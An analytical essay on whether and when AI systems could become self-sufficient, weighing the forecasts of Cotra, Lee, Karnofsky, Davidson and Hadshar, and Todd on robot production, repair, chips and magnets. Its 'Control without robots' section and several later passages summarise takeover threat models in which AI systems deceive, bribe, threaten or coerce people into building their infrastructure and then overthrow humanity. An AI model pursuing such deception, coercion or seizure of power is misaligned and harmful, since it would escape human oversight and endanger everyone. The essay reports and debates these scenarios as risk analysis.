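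The milestone depends on what robots are actually doing as well as on what AI systems can do. If an AI system could run power plants through robots but people still did the work, the robots would not be in place when the people died. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies already automate their own work as fast as they can. That may be true of chip designers but is less obviously true of mines and power companies, although she suggests that AI companies could take over suppliers that move too slowly.

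In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades automation by what would happen if people stopped working in an industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce at least some output alone. Today's tractors fall short of this because they would produce no food without people. An industry reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A barely self-sufficient fleet would be near adequacy, so it might be far less productive than the human economy it replaced.

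### Control without robots

An AI system does not need robots to gain power if people will work for it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI system could run several hundred million copies for a year with the computing power used to train it. The copies could earn money and get people to rent servers and land for them through payment, deception or threats. The property would nominally belong to people, so the authorities might not recognise the danger until the AI systems had their own weapons and factories. Karnofsky presents this as speculation, and he assumes that the AI systems work together and want to overthrow humanity.

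AI Impacts answers that an AI system would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than persuading a small group it has picked. This is a good reply if the workers know whom they are serving, but a poor one for ordinary employment, because a technician at a power station will probably keep working as long as the wages arrive, whoever controls the company. *One does not simply replace the humans* treats paid cooperation as a reason for optimism, since an AI system that needs workers has to be useful to them. One reader replied that people could still go without power for a while and then die.

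Cotra accepts much of this objection. She writes that AI systems could coerce or manipulate people into building what the systems need, and might keep firm control of the world even while people still did key physical tasks. multipliercg cites her for the stronger claim that any lasting AI takeover requires self-sufficiency, but her post does not support that claim. If AI systems depend on workers, they have a reason to keep the workers alive, but they may still take control of governments and companies.

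The argument also assumes that the AI system has long-term goals, as AI Impacts concedes, and that it judges its own abilities correctly. An AI system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but also less reason to avoid destroying itself. One that overestimated its robots could kill people by mistake and then fail.

Another weakness is that a fleet could keep running long after humanity was gone, using what people left behind, without meeting Cotra's definition. Suppose an AI system ran a tenth of the surviving processors at a time and stored the rest. If each lasted six years in use, the supply would last 60 years in principle, though stored electronics also age. Robots would have to swap the processors and keep some power stations or solar farms running, but they would not have to make a chip for decades.

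New biological technology might replace robots. Cotra suggests in her debate with Lee that a very intelligent AI system could direct people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this path a very low probability. Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop. Nobody has built a machine of this kind that can do industrial work, and *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* points out that engineered biology offers no obvious way to make graphics processors. The same post predicts that robotic factories would work but that people would notice them.

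### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Informed people disagree widely about when AI might become self-sufficient, as the 2026 exchange between Cotra and Lee shows. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years, and she wrote in her January post that it might happen within five. Lee thinks the chance within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

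Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ partly because they rely on different precedents. Cotra expects large gains in general intelligence, after which AI systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's robots need. Lee reasons from Starship's delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked years before they became common. He doesn't think anyone has a working humanoid prototype yet, and he expects that going from one to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

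Cotra believes humanoids are not very useful today mainly because their control is poor. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and points to energy use and durability.

A robot's performance under remote control can help settle this, because a person supplies the intelligence and the robot only the body. In RoboColosseum, people could steer the Unitree G1 through tasks that no policy ever completed. The body was evidently good enough for easy jobs like folding a towel or hanging up keys, which supports Cotra. But weak fingers and fraying cables would hold back even a skilled operator who tried to overhaul a pump, so Lee is probably right about repair work.

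**Repair.** Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and that must go back to the factory. He argues that such a robot would not pay for itself even if production costs fell as predictably as they did for solar panels. He also thinks companies will often prefer a simpler, sturdier machine that does 90 per cent of the job while a person brings it the parts.

A self-sustaining fleet could keep operating even if its robots lost money, but the robots would still have to supply the labour for repairs. If a robot breaks after every 100 hours of work and a repair takes five robot-hours, the fleet spends about 5 per cent of its working time on repairs. If making the spare part takes another 45 robot-hours, the share rises to 50 per cent. Humanoid makers do not publish enough about breakdowns to show which figure is closer to reality.

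**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AI systems could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

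The profit motive is strong but may be uneven. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, noted that a shortage of trained people is holding back new chip factories in the United States. Lee replied that factories have probably automated most routine tasks, and that people are there to fix the machines. Faults are rare and varied, which makes them the hardest part to train for. Trial and error is also slow, because an advanced chip takes around three months to make. An AI system would have a much better chance if it learned the trade alongside human experts than if it began after they had gone.

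Cotra and Lee differ on how many people a robot fleet would still need. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people doing odd jobs around them. These people would not need expertise, because AI systems could watch through head cameras and instruct them through earpieces. Lee thinks this arrangement is possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces are far apart and people would have to be near each one.

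Suppose a supply chain contains work for 100 million people. If robots do 99 per cent of it, one million people are still needed, and getting down to 10,000 requires robots to do 99.99 per cent. Every tenfold cut in the human workforce requires robots to take over nine tenths of the work that people still do. If one person can rescue about 16 unreliable robots, as estimated earlier, 100 million robots would need about six million people.

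Cotra thinks the number of people AI systems depend on matters more than the date they become fully self-sufficient. A million workers could probably stop a hostile AI system by refusing to work, but a few hundred might be frightened, bribed or willing to help it. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants somebody to map the whole production chain and track how the number falls, but nobody appears to have published such a map.

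Both would change their minds if humanoids developed at an unexpected pace. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. He would also watch their cost and how easily they can be repaired. Shipments are rising rapidly, but few of those robots go to factories or warehouses, and there is hardly any public evidence on repairs. Cotra would watch progress in robot hands, general-purpose robot models and the automation of chip and power production, including by specialised machines. The rapid gains of robot models in 2026 fit her forecast better than Lee's, though laboratory tests are weak evidence of how robots would perform in mines.

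### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their numbers might grow much faster than any industry has ever grown. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls this an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

Their model has three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. The note estimates that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12, which the note rounds to about 10. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of different machines work together to build more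 factories. In the third, much smaller machines take over, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

The tenfold gain in the first stage assumes that ordinary workers and firms could get close to the best ones. A comment under *The industrial explosion*, the note's forum version, relays an objection from David Manheim, who thinks the gain may be larger because the best workers may be many times better than average. The estimate could also be too high, because top firms may have better machines, customers or locations, which advice through an earpiece would not provide.

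Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of a robot economy in two ways. The first divides the value of physical capital by what that capital produces in a year. US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 (the note has "bn", evidently a slip):

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

They expect AI management to cut this by a factor of two to four, and so arrive at roughly a year or less.

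The second method asks how soon a humanoid would earn its own price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average productivity would do six times as much, worth $240,000. At $100,000 per robot, it would repay its cost in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or about five months

The two then lengthen this to between one and two years, because a fast-growing fleet needs new factories and building them quickly is expensive. Cheaper AI labour in robot production brings the figure back to about a year. They give this method less weight.

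Both methods assume that robots can already replace people completely, so neither predicts when growth will start. The first also leaves out wear, as well as the mines, power stations and railways that supply US factories. Many of these suppliers need more capital than the factories do for each dollar of output. Davidson and Hadshar summarise the first doubling time as about a year, but end their appendix with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

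After the first doubling, growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, cost halves after production doubles a certain number of times. The note's figure is about three doublings for the economy as a whole, and likely one to five for robots. When a robot costs half as much to make, a fleet of a given size can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles.

The model's total time is easy to calculate. If the first doubling takes *d* years and each later doubling takes half as long after every *k* doublings, then

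*T* = *k* · *d* · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2 · *k* · *d*

With *d* = 1 and *k* = 3, the fleet would become infinite after six years. That is impossible, so some physical limit must end the growth earlier. The formula is still useful because it shows how much depends on the two inputs:

| First doubling time | Cost halves after 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
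| 3 years | 6 years | 18 years | 30 years |

A range of two to thirty years is too wide to settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. That period also begins only once robots can do everything. If people still had to do 1 per cent of the work, output could grow at most about a hundredfold before a shortage of people stopped it, even if every worker moved into that 1 per cent.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots could eventually double in number within days or weeks. They base this limit on animals with brains, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. One commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, and suggested that machines could beat it. Neither side can conclude much more from the comparison, because animals, unlike robots, don't need chip factories to reproduce.

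### What a cheap robot would cost to run

An industrial explosion also requires somebody to pay for the early robots. Benjamin Todd believes that demand would be enormous if robots could truly replace workers. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, started from a price of $100,000 and production of about 10,000 humanoids a year. He assumed that each doubling of production would cut the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar power. Ten doublings would then bring it down to

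$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

Hardware that costs $10,000 and runs continuously for three years works out at about $0.38 an hour. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which adds about another $0.38 an hour, and electricity adds around $0.03. Running the AI model might cost $10 an hour at first, but if that cost fell to a third of its level each year, it would be below two cents after six years. The total would then be roughly $0.80 an hour, and Todd thinks it could eventually fall below $0.20.

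Average humanoid prices are already well below the price Todd starts from, partly because many of today's humanoids are small. The weakest part of his estimate is working time, because idle hours and slow work raise the cost of each useful hour. But a robot that was idle half the time and worked at a quarter of human speed would still cost only $6.40 to do what a person does in an hour, which is cheap by US standards.

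Todd also considers converting car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80 kg robots, it would produce

90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

He thinks this might take less than five years. Without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots to a billion by doubling every year would take 17 years. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up*, a forum copy of the essay, guessed that superintelligent AI could raise production to a billion a year within about a year. Weight is a poor basis for comparing car and humanoid production, however, because a car is mostly sheet metal and castings, while a humanoid is full of small precision drives.

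### From 60,000 robots to 100 million

Lee's lower figure of 100 million robots is a reasonable target for a simple calculation, although nobody knows how many a self-sustaining fleet would need. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, as WAM reports. That implies growth of 70 per cent a year. If output starts at *P*₀ and multiplies by *g* every year, total production after *n* further years is

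*C* = *P*₀ · (*g*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (*g* − 1)

The table starts from 60,000 in 2026. The last column assumes that every robot works for three years.

| Yearly growth | Output in 2030 | Total passes 100 million in | Output in that year | Robots still working then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 171,000 | 2049 | 25 million | 59 million |
| 70% | 500,000 | 2039 | 59 million | 115 million |
| 100% (doubling) | 960,000 | 2036 | 61 million | 108 million |
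| 200% (tripling) | 4.9 million | 2033 | 131 million | 190 million |

Todd says many large companies have sustained a growth rate of 30 per cent. The starting number matters much less than the growth rate. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) projects that China alone will make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If production starts at 100,000 and doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in 2035, only a year earlier.

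Forecasts of shipments in 2030 are surprisingly close. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000, and Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million. But this agreement is weak evidence because forecasts keep changing. Morgan Stanley predicted in January that China would ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised this to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026). Makers, by contrast, have overestimated their production. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, yet in July 2026 it was still installing its first production lines.

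Production of a product also rarely doubles every year for ten years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for buyers who wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production doubled every 10 months for quadrupeds and every eight years for robotic arms. War has made production of complex products grow faster. In the Second World War, annual growth in US production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold for fighters and from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for tanks. That growth ended as soon as the demand did, and humanoids will need buyers with useful work for them long before output reaches 61 million a year.

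### When robots wear out

Wear barely changes the dates in the faster scenarios, because most of the robots are new. At 30 per cent growth it matters a lot, and more than 40 per cent of the robots have already gone by the time the total passes 100 million. Once output stops growing, the working fleet settles at

*S* = *P* · *L*

where *P* is yearly output and *L* is the lifetime in years. If production levelled off at 61 million a year, a three-year life would support a fleet of 184 million robots, but a one-year life would support only 61 million.

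If each robot lasts three years, keeping 100 million at work takes 33 million new ones a year, or about 91,000 a day. That daily output is more than the total number of humanoids all makers shipped from January 2025 to September 2026. If each robot lasts one year, the fleet would have to build 274,000 a day.

The three-year figure is an assumption. Todd uses it, and so does the newsletter General Robots in a calculation for a $60,000 robot. The think tank RethinkX's *Disruptive economics of humanoid robots* forecasts that owners will replace robots after three years, or about 20,000 working hours, because they will want newer models, not because the robots will break. No maker has published data on how long a large group of humanoids lasts in real work.

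A self-sustaining fleet must also build its own replacements. Suppose people would need 5,000 hours to make one humanoid, including its share of the labour for mines, power stations and factories. A robot that worked at human speed for a lifetime of 20,000 hours could make four successors. At a quarter of human speed, it could make only one, and the fleet would have no labour left for running data centres or for growth. The 5,000 hours are only an example, but working at a speed that is often acceptable in a home or warehouse could stop a fleet from sustaining itself.

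### Screws, magnets and chips

Denain and Rivière looked for the parts that would run out first if people tried to build robots as fast as possible. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. The tightest limit is on reducers, the precision gear units between motors and joints. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current production would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought reducers. For planetary roller screws, the limit is 1.5 million humanoids. A robot with very dexterous hands might need at least three times as many reducers.

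Factories can expand these supplies. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold rise in reducer output plausible by 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. With that jump in demand, they think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Tripling every year from 2026 would require 4.9 million, so the fastest row of the table already assumes such a jump. The doubling scenario needs 123 times as many planetary reducers by 2036 as today, or growth of about 62 per cent a year for ten years.

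The supply of magnets is as much a political limit on a robot fleet as a physical one. According to the investment bank William Blair's *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, actuators make up more than half the cost of building a humanoid, and strong neodymium magnets are another key input. If each robot needed 3 kg of these magnets, building 61 million robots a year would use about 184,000 tonnes, probably more than half of current world production. China makes most of them. When China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Musk said the restrictions had affected Optimus. A mature fleet could recover magnets from worn-out robots, so a shortage would mainly slow the fleet's growth.

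Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and factory workers run the expansion. A human-maintained fleet could use that arrangement and buy its screws and magnets. A self-sustaining fleet would also have to run the grinding machines that cut the screws, make the tools for those machines, and refine the metal for the magnets.

Chips would be even harder to make, because the most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. If one data-centre processor could direct ten robots, 100 million robots would need 10 million processors. If each processor lasted six years, the fleet would have to make about 1.7 million a year just to replace them, as well as the chips inside the robots. The fleet could use slower, simpler chips, but running its AI models would then take more chips and more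 electricity.
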